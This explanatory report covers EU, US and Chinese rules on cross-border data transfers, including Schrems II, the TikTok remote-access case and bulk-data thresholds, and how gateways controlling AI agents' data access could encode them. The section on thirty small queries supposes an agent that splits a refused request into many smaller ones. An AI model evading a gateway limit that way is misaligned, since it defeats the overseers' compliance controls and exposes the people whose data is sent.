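The *safeguards* part of the formula became harder to automate in July 2020, when the Court of Justice decided *Schrems II*, a case that arose from the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems's complaint about Facebook's transfers to the United States. The judgment is best known for annulling Privacy Shield, the EU-US arrangement of the time. It left standard contractual clauses valid, and a register can show whether such a contract is in force, but the Court pointed out that a contract binds the importer and not the importer's government.

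An exporter that relies on Article 46 therefore has to assess whether the data will have protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU once it arrives. Companies call the written result a *transfer impact assessment*. It covers the destination's surveillance laws, how the authorities use them and whether people can obtain redress. If the protection falls short, the exporter must adopt supplementary measures, such as encryption, and if those are not enough, it must suspend or stop the transfer. The Irish regulator's ruling on TikTok's remote access from China depended largely on an assessment of this kind.

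In the policy, *Safeguards* becomes a group of conditions:

```
Safeguards = InstrumentInForce
             and CoversThisTransfer
             and AssessmentPassed
             and MeasuresApplied
```

A decision point can only read the outcome of an assessment that people have already made, and recording that outcome only as "passed" would leave out too much. If the retailer's lawyers assessed Indian analysts opening one customer record at a time, their conclusion may not hold for an agent whose query returns ten thousand records. The register should therefore store the data, purposes and volume the lawyers considered, the measures they relied on and a review date. The policy can attach those measures to a Permit as obligations.

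Encryption gives little protection to the data sent to either of the retailer's recipients, because both the analyst and the model need it in readable form. In its recommendations after *Schrems II*, the EDPB considered two similar cases, a cloud provider that needs readable data and remote access within a corporate group. It could not envisage an effective technical measure for either where the powers of the destination country's authorities are excessive in practice.

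The clauses may also be the wrong ones, and a contract register would still list them as signed. The European Commission wrote its 2021 set for importers whose processing is not already subject to the GDPR. The EDPB noted in 2023 that the Commission was preparing another set for importers whose processing is.

### Which conditions software can decide

Some of the formula's conditions are facts stored in a database. Others are assessments that a person made earlier, and a few need judgment when the request arrives.

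| Condition | Part of the formula | How to decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's country and legal entity | Transfer | Database |
| Adequacy decision in force for the recipient | Adequacy | Database |
| Standard contractual clauses signed and in force | Safeguards | Database |
| Customer's explicit consent to this transfer | Derogation | Database |
| Recipient's role as controller or processor | Transfer | Earlier assessment |
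| Article 6 ground for the purpose | Lawful | Earlier assessment |
| Clauses suit the importer and cover this use | Safeguards | Earlier assessment |
| Destination's law lets the importer honour the clauses | Safeguards | Earlier assessment |
| Query limited to data necessary for the purpose | Lawful | **Judgment at the time** |
| Transfer necessary for a contract with the customer | Derogation | **Judgment at the time** |
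| Transfer occasional | Derogation | **Judgment at the time** |

The EDPB regards "controller" and "processor" as functional concepts, so a recipient's role depends on what each party actually does and requires a case-by-case analysis. The role can't simply be read from a database field, because a company's role can differ between two uses of the same data. A model provider that answers prompts on the retailer's instructions acts as a processor, but if it also trains its own models on the prompts, it probably acts as a controller for the training.

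Whether a particular disclosure is "necessary" depends on how it relates to its purpose. In the EDPB's example, the travel agency has to give the New York hotel Maria's details because the hotel cannot otherwise hold a room for her. The retailer, however, can fulfil its contract to deliver a customer's parcel without an American company analysing last month's returns. Outsourcing that analysis may be cheaper or better, but that does not make it necessary for the contract.

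The term "occasional" comes from the GDPR's preamble, which applies it to transfers based on a contract or a legal claim. The GDPR sets no numerical limit for it, and a count of tool calls could mislead in either direction. An agent might contact a hotel 40 times while arranging one trip, which a lawyer would probably see as one occasional dealing. Another agent might send a single record abroad every night for a year, which is systematic. Under the EDPB's 2018 guidelines on Article 49, giving an importer general, direct access to a database will usually not count as occasional, and many companies would connect an agent this way.

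Companies could use a language model to judge whether each requested transfer is necessary. If that were the agent's own model, the agent would be helping to authorise its own request. A separate model would avoid this, but the exporter would still be accountable for the judgment and might struggle to explain it to a regulator.

The retailer can instead make much of this judgment in advance. Its privacy team could decide that an investigation of returns needs the product, the date and the stated reason, but no names or addresses, and list the permitted columns under that purpose. The enforcement point then only has to compare the query's columns with the list. This works for routine tasks that the team has foreseen, but it is less suited to the open-ended work people tend to use agents for.

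The safest design for Article 49 never grants a derogation automatically. If no other route is available, the gateway refuses the request and refers it to a person, who can approve one transfer for a stated recipient, purpose and period. That approval becomes an attribute, and the agent can repeat its request. The delay is tolerable because derogations are reserved for specific situations, and a company that needs them every day is probably relying on the wrong article.

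### The retailer's two recipients

The Dutch retailer's agent discloses customer data to two companies abroad. We assume that the Indian subsidiary investigates returns on the retailer's instructions and that the retailer has hired the American model provider directly, which makes both companies processors. We also assume that the agent's query selects customers' names and addresses along with their orders.

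| Part of the formula | Indian subsidiary | American model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | True | True |
| Lawful | True if the privacy team has approved these columns for this purpose | Same |
| ExporterUnderGDPR | True: the retailer is Dutch | True |
| SeparateImporter | True: a subsidiary is a separate company | True |
| ThirdCountry | True: India | True: United States |
| Adequacy | **False:** no decision covers India | **True if the company is on the certified list** |
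| Safeguards | True if clauses are in force and the assessment covers this use | Same test, with its own clauses and assessment |
| Derogation | False | False |
| Result | Allow through Article 46 | Allow through Article 45 or 46 |

The columns are independent, and the agent may fetch the records only if both are Allow. If the American company is not certified and has signed no clauses, the analyst may lawfully see the records but the agent may not fetch them, because its software would send them to the United States before they reached India. The retailer can evaluate both disclosures before the query runs, as it would for several human recipients.

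*Lawful* deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of transfers. The analyst wants to know why returns went up, and names and addresses do little to explain that. A privacy team would therefore have good reason to leave them off the approved list, which would make the formula false for both recipients, whatever contracts are in place. The refusal is intended to make the agent drop those columns and try again.

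The American column changes if the retailer has hired the provider's Irish subsidiary. The disclosure to Ireland is not a transfer. If the Irish company then uses its American parent's servers, it becomes the exporter for that step, and the EDPB holds that the retailer remains responsible too. A policy in Frankfurt that takes the recipient's country from the contract would use "Ireland" and miss the transfer to the United States. The retailer therefore needs a register that records the chain of subcontractors through to the company that runs the model.

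If the Irish company instead keeps all the data in the EEA, there is no transfer, even though American authorities may be able to demand the data through the parent. The EDPB's Danish example covers this case. A transfer would occur only if the Irish company complied with such a demand, and that transfer would not pass through the retailer's gateway as a tool call. The retailer has to assess that risk before it hires the company.

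The formula is hardest to apply when the Indian subsidiary hired the American provider and sends on data it received from Europe. If the GDPR does not apply directly to the subsidiary, *ExporterUnderGDPR* is False, *Transfer* is False, and the formula, read literally, allows the disclosure. This is wrong because Article 44 extends Chapter V's protection to *onward transfers* from one third country to another, and standard contractual clauses also restrict them. The policy author can fix this by treating the first criterion as met for any data an organisation received under Chapter V. The software can apply that rule only if the data's origin is recorded, and an agent's context usually mixes text from many sources.

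### Why adequacy needs a live lookup

Most adequacy decisions cover a country or a sector, but the American one covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. An access policy therefore can't rely on a list of adequate countries. Including "US" would wrongly treat every American company as covered, and omitting it would wrongly exclude the framework's members. Bloomberg Law's *How EU–US Data Privacy Plan Might Fare in CJEU Appeal* (2025) describes the framework as a self-certification system. A company publicly commits to a set of privacy principles, and the US Department of Commerce adds it to a public list. Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026.

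The policy has to look up the particular company. It should match the legal entity in the contract, because a provider's brand name may cover several companies and only some of them may be certified. It should also check what the certification covers, since the list distinguishes human-resources data from other data. Companies must renew their certification every year, and one that doesn't loses its active status and may not tell its customers.

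The Court of Justice can also invalidate the whole decision, as it did with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, the decision's predecessors (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). In *Schrems II*, the Court ended Privacy Shield without a grace period, so a policy with Privacy Shield written into it would have kept returning Permit after that legal basis was gone.

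The policy information point therefore needs current information on whether the adequacy decision is in force and whether the company is on the list. A local copy of the list is a reasonable backup if the policy limits its age. If the lookup fails and the copy is too old, the Article 45 rule should return Indeterminate and leave the decision to the Article 46 rule.

The software should also repeat the check before each call to the model. An agent's context goes back to the model in every round, so a customer's address that entered it at nine o'clock may go to the United States again at noon, and each transmission is a disclosure. A check made only when the agent queries the database would miss a later change in whether the transfer is allowed.

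### The challenges to the Data Privacy Framework

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the adequacy decision soon after the Commission adopted it in July 2023. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court, the US body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance, was not independent, and that US intelligence agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. He also raised arguments about automated decisions and security. The General Court dismissed the whole action on 3 September 2025. According to Clifford Chance (2025), it reasoned on automated decisions and security that adequacy does not require identical protection.

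Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. In the notice of appeal on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, he asks the Court of Justice to set the judgment aside and annul the adequacy decision, or else send the case back. The Court had not ruled when Duball reported on the case on 19 November 2026, so the framework remained a valid ground for transfers.

The Court may dismiss the appeal without ruling on its merits. Theodore Christakis, a law professor, predicted in a discussion published by the Cross-Border Data Forum that it would find the appeal inadmissible. Someone who challenges a general EU act normally has to show that it affects them individually, and Latombe is in the same position as millions of other users. Another participant expected the Court to be eager to rule on the merits. If Christakis is right, the framework would stay in place without a judgment on American surveillance law,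 and a later challenge could raise the same issues through a national court, as both *Schrems* cases did.

A separate threat comes from the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises companies make under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, Schrems's campaign group noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the adequacy decision and called on the European Commission to withdraw the decision. The EDPB asked the Commission in July to review the framework. Schrems was drafting a new challenge in August but had not filed it by mid-November.

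Officials on both sides have played down the ruling. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the Department of Commerce, told a conference in November that the FTC could still enforce companies' commitments and that he saw no practical impact. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the matter was under "ongoing assessment". She added that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access, and did not affect the other transfer tools.

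Klingvall's distinction matters for a company that plans to fall back on standard contractual clauses. If the Court annulled the adequacy decision because the FTC lacks independence, the retailer's clauses with its model provider could probably continue, since they rely on other institutions for enforcement. If the Court annulled it because of surveillance, the same findings would undermine the transfer impact assessment behind those clauses. A policy that switches automatically from Article 45 to Article 46 would then keep returning Permit based on an outdated assessment. To prevent this, the register can link each US transfer impact assessment to the adequacy decision and suspend both until a lawyer has read the judgment.

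### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, a broad revision of the EU's digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025, has not changed the transfer rules so far. The Commission's proposal did not amend Chapter V. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position, adds a slight amendment to Article 49 for cooperation on tax. The amendment would not help a retailer, and neither would the accompanying recital, which would confirm that the public-interest derogation can cover tax data that governments exchange "on a periodic or automated basis", with appropriate safeguards.

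A change to the definition of personal data would have had more effect on the formula. The Commission proposed that information should not necessarily count as personal for every organisation just because someone could use it to identify a person. *Personal* might then have been true for the retailer, which can connect an order number to a customer, but false for a model provider that sees only the number. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* listed as an open issue how transfer risk assessments would treat data that is personal for the exporter but not for the importer.

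The member states rejected that change. They agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names and similar details with codes. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, and negotiations with the Council cannot begin until it does. For now, a policy author should not mark order data as non-personal merely because the agent has removed the names.

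## TikTok's controlled remote access from China

Between July 2020 and May 2023, employees of TikTok's sister companies in China could view European users' data on servers in Singapore and the United States once TikTok had approved their access. TikTok had signed standard contractual clauses with those companies and had assessed Chinese law with the help of a Chinese law firm. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), TikTok's lead supervisor under the GDPR, nevertheless found the transfers unlawful in April 2025, and the Irish High Court upheld that finding in June 2026. Because TikTok had approved the access, the case shows that an access-control system can work as designed and still allow unlawful transfers.

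### How employees in China got access

The exporter was TikTok's Irish company, and the importers were companies in China that belonged to TikTok's parent, ByteDance. There were 26 importers in October 2021 and 16 a year later. Their staff fixed bugs, investigated security incidents, looked for payment fraud and developed machine-learning models. The data they could request included direct messages, payment details and users' approximate locations.

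The Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2025), the full decision, contains TikTok's account of the procedure:

1. An employee requested access to a particular resource, usually a database or a software application, and gave a business need for it.
2. The request went through an approval process that depended on how sensitive the resource was.
3. In certain cases, extra rules applied if the employee worked in a different region from the users, as when someone in China requested European data.
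4. An approval covered only what the employee's role required and generally lasted no more than 12 months.
5. To use it, the employee logged in, connected to the company network and signed in to the application or database. The system kept a log.

Approval to use an application included access to its encrypted data in readable form, because the application would not work properly otherwise. Employees approved to use a database needed a separate permission to read the encrypted parts.

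These controls use many of the attributes that the Dutch retailer would need, including the requester's role and location, the region and sensitivity of the data, and an expiry date. The main difference is that TikTok's managers judged the business need once, and the software then enforced their approval for up to a year, however many records the employee opened.

From December 2022, TikTok signed the clauses with only one company, Beijing Zitiao Network Technology, which engaged the other 15. A policy that checked for a direct contract between TikTok and an engineer's employer would have failed for most of these companies, so the contract register would have had to record the whole chain of contracts.

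### TikTok's argument about storage

In its assessments, TikTok accepted that parts of Chinese law fall short of EU standards. It considered China's laws on terrorism, espionage, cybersecurity and intelligence work, among others, but argued that a territoriality principle made them irrelevant here. On its reading, Chinese authorities cannot lawfully compel anyone in China to provide data stored outside the country, and the servers were outside China.

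This argument is serious because *Schrems II* requires an exporter to consider whether the destination's authorities can override the contract, and TikTok offered a legal reason why they could not. Remote viewing should also usually carry less risk than sending a copy, although the GDPR counts both as transfers. Officials can seize an importer's copy years later, whereas an exporter can withdraw an employee's remote access the same day, and little or nothing may remain on the employee's computer.

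The weak point in TikTok's argument was the word "stored". A computer in Beijing has to process a record to display it, and TikTok accepted that this was processing in China. It cited dictionary definitions of storage to argue that a computer displaying data does not keep it for later use. That may be correct usage, but it does not rule out officials demanding the data while it is on the computer. In *Data transfers at the Irish courts*, a podcast episode on the case, Bateman gives the example of data in the memory of an engineer's laptop in Beijing.

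### The decision of 30 April 2025

The dispute was about safeguards. TikTok agreed that its system transferred personal data to China, and the DPC relied on the EDPB's guidance that displaying personal data on a screen in a third country is a transfer if the other criteria are met.

China has no adequacy decision, so TikTok depended on the clauses and its supplementary measures. According to the Data Protection Commission's summary, TikTok failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" that users' data had protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. Simmons & Simmons' *International data transfers* (2026), a law firm's commentary, traces this to TikTok's belief that the territoriality principle kept the Chinese laws from applying. TikTok therefore did not examine those laws in enough detail to establish how well the data was protected in China, or which extra measures would make up for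 any shortfall.

The DPC regarded TikTok's measures, including encryption, as general security against unauthorised access. The measures did not address access that Chinese law might allow. If an official orders an engineer to open a record, the engineer still has the right role, a valid approval and a connection to the right network. The access-control system has no attribute that distinguishes this request from the engineer's ordinary work, so it would permit both.

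TikTok could not use the Article 49 derogations either, because the transfers were systematic, repetitive and continuous. The DPC fined it €485 million for the transfers and judged the infringement highly negligent, even though TikTok had carried out assessments. It also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers and to stop processing in China any European data that was there because of the remote access. Both orders were to take effect after six months.

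A second fine, of €45 million, was for TikTok's privacy policy, which until December 2022 did not name China as a destination or explain that staff there could view data held in Singapore and the United States. If a company keeps a list of the countries named in its current privacy policy, the decision point can catch part of this mistake by refusing transfers to any country not on the list.

### The data on servers in China

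Throughout the inquiry, TikTok wrongly told the DPC that it stored no European user data in China. According to PPC Land's *Irish regulator rules remote access constitutes data transfer*, TikTok discovered in February 2025 that some data was on Chinese servers, moved it to Singapore on 21 March, deleted the Chinese copies on 26 March and told the DPC on 9 April. By then, the DPC had sent its draft decision to the other European regulators. The DPC confined the decision to remote access and in July opened a separate inquiry into the stored data.

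A TikTok spokesperson said that monitoring introduced under Project Clover, the company's European data-security programme, had found the problem. In IAPP's *Ireland's DPC finalizes TikTok decision with potential data transfer ban*, the spokesperson described the programme as "working as intended". The monitoring found data stored in China that TikTok had missed for years. TikTok's legal argument depended on the data being stored outside China, so its premise was false for this data.

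Every access has to pass through the enforcement point, a requirement security engineers call *complete mediation*. Controls on remote viewing cannot protect a copy that people or programs can reach by another route. An exporter that relies on where data is stored should therefore search its servers regularly for stray copies. If it finds one, the policy information point should update the location attribute, and the policy should stop relying on any assessment that assumed the old value.

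### Project Clover

Project Clover combines data storage in Europe, pseudonymisation, gateways that control employees' access, and monitoring by an outside security company. It has included data centres in Ireland and Norway, and TikTok puts its cost at €12 billion. TikTok sent the DPC a technical report on the project in September 2023. The infringement finding covers transfers only up to 17 May 2023, so later measures could not change it, but the DPC took them into account when it chose its orders.

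The parts of Clover address different risks. A gateway can limit what an employee opens, but an official could still compel the employee to use whatever access remains. Outside monitoring makes a company's claims about its data flows more credible and may reveal unexpected copies, but it does not restrict the authorities' powers.

Pseudonymisation comes closer to answering the DPC's objection. If an engineer in Beijing sees only codes and the key stays in Europe, an official who compels the engineer will also get only codes. This works best for technical data such as crash reports, because the content of a video, a direct message or a detailed activity record may itself identify someone. Whether Clover gave enough protection therefore depends on which data staff in China could still read, and in what form.

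### The High Court's judgments

TikTok appealed in May 2025 and asked the court to put the two orders on hold. In *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission* (Mulcahy, 2025), TikTok said that compliance would cost it billions of euros, most of which it could not recover if it won. The DPC said that continued transfers put the fundamental rights of 159 million monthly users at risk. The judge, Rory Mulcahy, granted the request in November.

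The main judgment, *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission* (Mulcahy, 2026), upheld both findings of infringement on 3 June 2026. *The TikTok Decision* (Arthur Cox, 2026), a law firm's briefing, explains the reasoning. The court rejected TikTok's argument that an exporter only needs to satisfy itself that the protection is adequate, which it considered unworkable. If the law requires an assessment, the judge wrote, "it must be a requirement to carry out an adequate assessment". A regulator may therefore examine whether an exporter's assessment demonstrates that the protection is adequate. The regulator does not have to investigate the foreign law itself, and finding a gap in the exporter's assessment can be enough.

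TikTok lost because it had to prove its case and had left out the processing on computers in China. The infringement finding therefore does not establish that Chinese authorities could lawfully demand the data or that they ever obtained any. TikTok's reading of the territoriality principle could still be correct.

According to Arthur Cox, the DPC had made two errors. It had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law that TikTok submitted, and it had given no basis for concluding that Clover did not justify different orders. The court held that these errors did not affect the infringement findings but might have affected the orders, so it set the orders aside and sent the question back to the DPC.

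The DPC was reconsidering the ban at the end of June (The Irish Times, *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*, 2026). TikTok could continue the transfers in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*. The June judgment also confirmed that the DPC was entitled to impose fines but left the amounts for later. Mulcahy delivered a further judgment on the fines on 30 June (*TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner*, 2026). Two weeks later, *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court* (Newman, 2026) reported that the EU's Court of Justice was due to give guidance relevant to that part of the appeal.

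These proceedings would be hard to represent as a single "transfer banned" attribute. If TikTok had set it to true when the DPC announced its decision, the policy would have blocked transfers before any order took effect. Setting it to false after the June judgment would be accurate but would not make the transfers lawful. The court upheld a finding about the period before Clover, and the DPC still has to decide what to do about it. A register needs separate fields for an order's status and the company's own legal conclusion, and a policy should allow transfers only if both are favourable.

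### A correct decision based on a wrong value

The GDPR formula divides *Safeguards* into four conditions. An access-control system at TikTok could have recorded all four as true in early 2023.

| Condition | Value TikTok could have recorded | Outcome of the case |
|---|---|---|
| InstrumentInForce | True: clauses in effect since 19 December 2022 | Not the reason for the infringement |
| CoversThisTransfer | True: the agreement listed the companies, purposes and data | Not the reason for the infringement |
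| AssessmentPassed | True: assessment dated 19 December 2022 | **Assessment inadequate** |
| MeasuresApplied | True: approvals, encryption and logs | **Measures did not address access under Chinese law** |

With these values, a decision point would correctly return Permit, but the transfer would still be unlawful because the exporter could not show that its conclusion about China was sound. The repairs for missing attributes would not help, since every value is present and comes from a trusted issuer. The access log can prove that an approved engineer opened a record for an approved purpose, but the DPC wanted proof of how well the data was protected in China.

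A company can make the assessment more useful to the software by recording its assumptions as separate attributes. In TikTok's case, the register might have contained "no processing in China" as a condition of the favourable conclusion. The enforcement point has data showing that the engineer's computer is in China, so the policy could have detected the contradiction on the first request and referred it to the lawyers. But if the lawyers had written "no storage in China", the same check would have passed, because the software can only compare the recorded assumption with the facts. A person has to notice that the assumption is the wrong one.

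TikTok gave the DPC five assessments during the inquiry, dated from October 2021 to July 2024, as Chinese law, the importers and the security measures changed. If each log entry identifies the assessment in force at the time, the exporter can later show which one it relied on for a particular transfer. The register should also allow a value such as "disputed", because neither "passed" nor "failed" adequately describes the almost two years between May 2023, when the DPC sent TikTok its provisional findings, and the final decision.

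### An agent using an engineer's approval

Suppose an engineer in Beijing has a 12-month approval to investigate crashes and gives the task to an agent. Like the retailer's lawyers, the manager who approved the access probably expected a person's pace, but the agent could work much faster and every request would still match the approval. Limiting the number of records, or requiring a new approval for each investigation, would keep the agent's access closer to what the manager expected.

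The choice of tool also affects what the agent can read. Under TikTok's rules, an agent connected to an approved application would receive readable data immediately, while one connected to the underlying database would need a second permission for the encrypted parts. A company that connects its agents through existing applications could therefore skip the second permission without changing any policy.

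An agent could also undermine TikTok's argument. If the agent's software runs on the engineer's laptop and saves tool results in a session history, data that the engineer was only supposed to view is stored in China. The territoriality principle, as TikTok described it, would no longer cover that data.

Running the agent's software and model in Europe would avoid those copies and could reduce the transfer to China. The agent could read the crash records there and send the engineer a description of the fault without any user data. The company would still have to check each answer before it reached Beijing, because quoting a user's name or message would also be a transfer.

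## United States and Chinese rules that count people over time

Under the US Justice Department's Data Security Program and China's export provisions, an organisation's duties change once it has made data on enough people available abroad. A decision about one request can therefore depend on all the earlier ones. TikTok's software, by contrast, enforced an approval in the same way whether an engineer opened one record or a million.

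### The Data Security Program

The program, Part 202 of Title 28 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, took effect in April 2025, and its audit and reporting duties followed in October. The final rule, the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), restricts deals in which a US person gives a *country of concern* or a *covered person* access to sensitive data about Americans. The countries are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Covered persons include:

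- companies organised or based in one of these countries
- foreign companies at least half owned by these countries or by other covered persons
- foreign individuals who work for one of these governments or for a covered company
- foreign individuals who mainly live in one of these countries.

The department can also designate anyone else, including Americans.

Citizenship alone does not make someone a covered person. A Russian citizen who lives in Germany and works for a German company is not covered, but a German who works in Berlin for a company based in China is. A policy that tested nationality, as the export-control profile's samples do, would wrongly treat the Russian as covered and the German as not covered.

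Deciding whether a company is a covered person can require adding up indirect ownership stakes. In one of the department's examples, a resident of China owns 50% of company A, which owns all of B and C. B owns 20% of company D, and C owns 30%. D is a covered person because the two stakes add up to 50%. A policy information point would need an ownership register to work this out.

The rule applies to four kinds of deal. It prohibits *data brokerage*, which means selling data, licensing access to it or making a similar commercial exchange, with covered persons if the data is bulk. Vendor, employment and investment agreements are *restricted*, so a US company may go ahead if it meets federal security requirements, runs a written compliance programme, commissions an annual audit and keeps records for ten years. The rule prohibits giving a covered person bulk genomic or related biological data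 under any of the four.

Employment is on the list because the US rule depends on whether a covered person gets access to the data, even if there is no separate importer. Under the GDPR, George did not make a transfer when he read his employer's database from abroad. By contrast, a US company that hires someone living in China and lets them read bulk health data has entered a restricted transaction.

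### What counts as bulk

The thresholds vary with the sensitivity of the data.

| Data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 US persons |
| Epigenomic, proteomic or transcriptomic data | 1,000 US persons |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 US persons |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 US devices |
| Personal health data | 10,000 US persons |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 US persons |
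| Covered personal identifiers, such as an advertising ID with an IP address | 100,000 US persons |
| A combination of these | The lowest that applies |

The total includes all covered transactions between the same US person and the same foreign party over the preceding 12 months. Under the rule, data must "meet or exceed" thresholds that are phrased as "more than" a number, so it is unclear whether a total equal to that number counts. A policy that keeps the total below the number in the table is safe on either reading.

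The rule counts data even if it is anonymised, pseudonymised or encrypted. An obligation to mask fields may help a company meet the security requirements, but it does not reduce the number of people counted.

A data catalogue that gives each column a fixed category will also miss some covered data. The rule excludes a name linked to an email address as ordinary contact data, but if an IP address is linked to them, all three become covered personal identifiers. An agent could send names with email addresses on Monday and the same email addresses with IP addresses on Tuesday, and the recipient could join the two files.

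*Government-related data* has no minimum number of people. It includes sensitive data that a party markets as being about current or recent US government staff, for example as data on "active duty" personnel. An agent preparing a file for sale might write such a description itself after the decision point has approved every column.

However, inferences alone do not count. For example, the frequently asked questions in the Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025) say that a hotel payment may be personal financial data, but the inference that the guest is interested in business travel is not. An agent that sends a foreign partner only its inferences, without the underlying records or identifiers, may add nothing to the total.

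The thresholds have not changed since the rule took effect. The only amendment listed on the Department of Justice's programme page, *Data Security*, is an April 2025 correction of a wrong cross-reference. In August 2026, *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) described the same six countries and the same 12-month total. It gave the maximum civil penalty as $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

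Private plaintiffs have also begun to use the rule, although it gives them no right to sue. They sue under federal wiretap law and cite a breach of the rule as the wrongful purpose that makes an interception unlawful despite consent. In June 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let one such case proceed against an advertising company accused of sending Americans' data to the Chinese retailer Temu. The judge found it plausible that the company had violated the rule, according to Law360's *Ad Seller Can't Shake Wiretap Suit Over Temu Data Transfers*, but the court has not decided whether it did.

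### China's annual bands

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) set its current thresholds in the *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows*, which took effect on 22 March 2024. Most companies' duties depend on how many people's data they have exported since 1 January of the current year.

| Data exported since 1 January | Duty |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data, fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three procedures below |
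| Ordinary personal data, 100,000 to 999,999 people | Standard contract, filed with the CAC, or certification |
| Ordinary personal data, 1 million people or more | CAC security assessment |
| Sensitive personal data, fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract, filed with the CAC, or certification |
| Sensitive personal data, 10,000 people or more | CAC security assessment |

Sensitive data includes health records, biometrics, financial accounts and any data about children under 14. Transferring even one person's sensitive data requires a contract or certification. Transfers of "important data", a category tied to national security and the economy, need an assessment at any volume, as do transfers of personal data by operators of critical infrastructure. The provisions exempt some transfers, such as those needed to book a customer's hotel abroad. The measures on certification that took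 effect on 1 January 2026 use the same bands.

China counts the people whose data a company sends to all foreign recipients in a calendar year. The American rule uses a separate total for each recipient, and that total does not reset in January. If a Chinese hotel group sends data on 60,000 guests to an analytics firm in Singapore and on 60,000 other guests to one in Germany, its Chinese total is 120,000, so it needs a contract or certification. Under the American rule, the total for each firm would be 60,000. If a company instead sends one recipient data on 80,000 people in December and 80,000 others in January, the Chinese total is 80,000 in each year, while the American total reaches 160,000.

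A company that crosses a Chinese threshold must usually complete a procedure before it continues transferring data. The CAC has 45 working days for a security assessment and can extend that. If the policy just refuses the request that would bring the count to one million people, the agent's work may stop for two months or more, so the counter should alert the company's lawyers well before the count gets that high.

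### Thirty small queries

Suppose an American weather app sells advertising space, and an advertising exchange based in Shanghai asks it for the advertising IDs and IP addresses of every US user who saw a campaign in June. The Justice Department uses nearly the same facts as an example of data brokerage that is prohibited once the total passes 100,000 users in 12 months.

The app company has an agent run one query for each day of the campaign and send each result to the exchange. The agent's policy denies any request by a covered person for data on 100,000 people or more. Each query returns 6,000 users, and from the second day on, 2,000 of them have appeared in earlier results.

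| Query | People in this result | Sum of all results | Different people sent | Decision on this request alone | Decision using the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | Permit | Permit |
| 17 | 6,000 | 102,000 | 70,000 | Permit | Permit |
| 24 | 6,000 | 144,000 | 98,000 | Permit | Permit |
| 25 | 6,000 | 150,000 | 102,000 | **Permit** | **Deny** |
| 30 | 6,000 | 180,000 | 122,000 | **Permit** | **Deny** |

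The decision point receives the same information for the 25th request as for the first, apart from the date, so if the policy permits one, it permits the other. A lower limit on each request would not solve this, because an agent limited to 1,000 people per request could still cross the threshold with a little over 100 requests.

An agent might split the task for harmless reasons, such as a tool that returns results in pages or a context window too small for the full list. It might also split the task because the gateway refused a single query as too large. The rule separately prohibits transactions meant to evade it, and a log showing a refusal followed by 30 smaller requests could look like evasion.

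The company violates the prohibition only if it acts "knowingly", but this includes what it reasonably should have known. It could hardly claim ignorance, because its own gateway logs contain the figures.

### Keeping the count

The company can add a ledger that records, for each recipient and type of data, which people it has sent and when. A policy information point then supplies the total as an attribute:

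```
N = number of different people in
    this result
    + everything sent to this recipient in the last 12 months

Permit only if N is present and N < 100,000
```

A request therefore cannot receive a Permit while the ledger is offline. For China, the ledger would instead cover all foreign recipients together and reset each 1 January.

The table shows why the ledger has to count each person only once. Adding up the query results would stop the agent at query 17, when it had sent data on far fewer than 100,000 people. Repeats are harder to identify if one database lists users by advertising ID and another by email address. If the company has sent data on 70,000 people from the first and 50,000 from the second, the true total is between 70,000 and 120,000, and a cautious policy has to use 120,000.

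Giving each person a common identifier would make the count exact, but it would also link records the company had kept apart. Instead of the identifiers, the ledger can store keyed hashes, which are scrambled codes that only the holder of a secret key can reproduce. It could also use an approximate method such as HyperLogLog, which estimates the number of different people from a small summary, typically to within 1 or 2%. The company would then have to set its limit a few thousand people lower to allow for the error.

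Suppose the total is 98,000 and two agents running in parallel each request data on 1,500 new people. If both requests reach the decision point before either result enters the ledger, the decision point reads 98,000 both times, calculates 99,500 and returns Permit. The real total becomes 101,000, which is over the limit. To prevent this, the ledger has to check the total and reserve places for the new people in one indivisible step. The second request is then checked against 99,500 and refused.

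Before a query runs, nobody knows how many people its result will include or how many of them have not already been counted. The gateway could reserve enough room under the limit for the largest possible result and release the unused part afterwards, but this may block other agents unnecessarily. A more exact method is to run the query, hold the result inside the company, count the people and only then ask for a decision on sending it. If a covered person runs the agent's model, the gateway has to complete these steps before the result enters the model's context.

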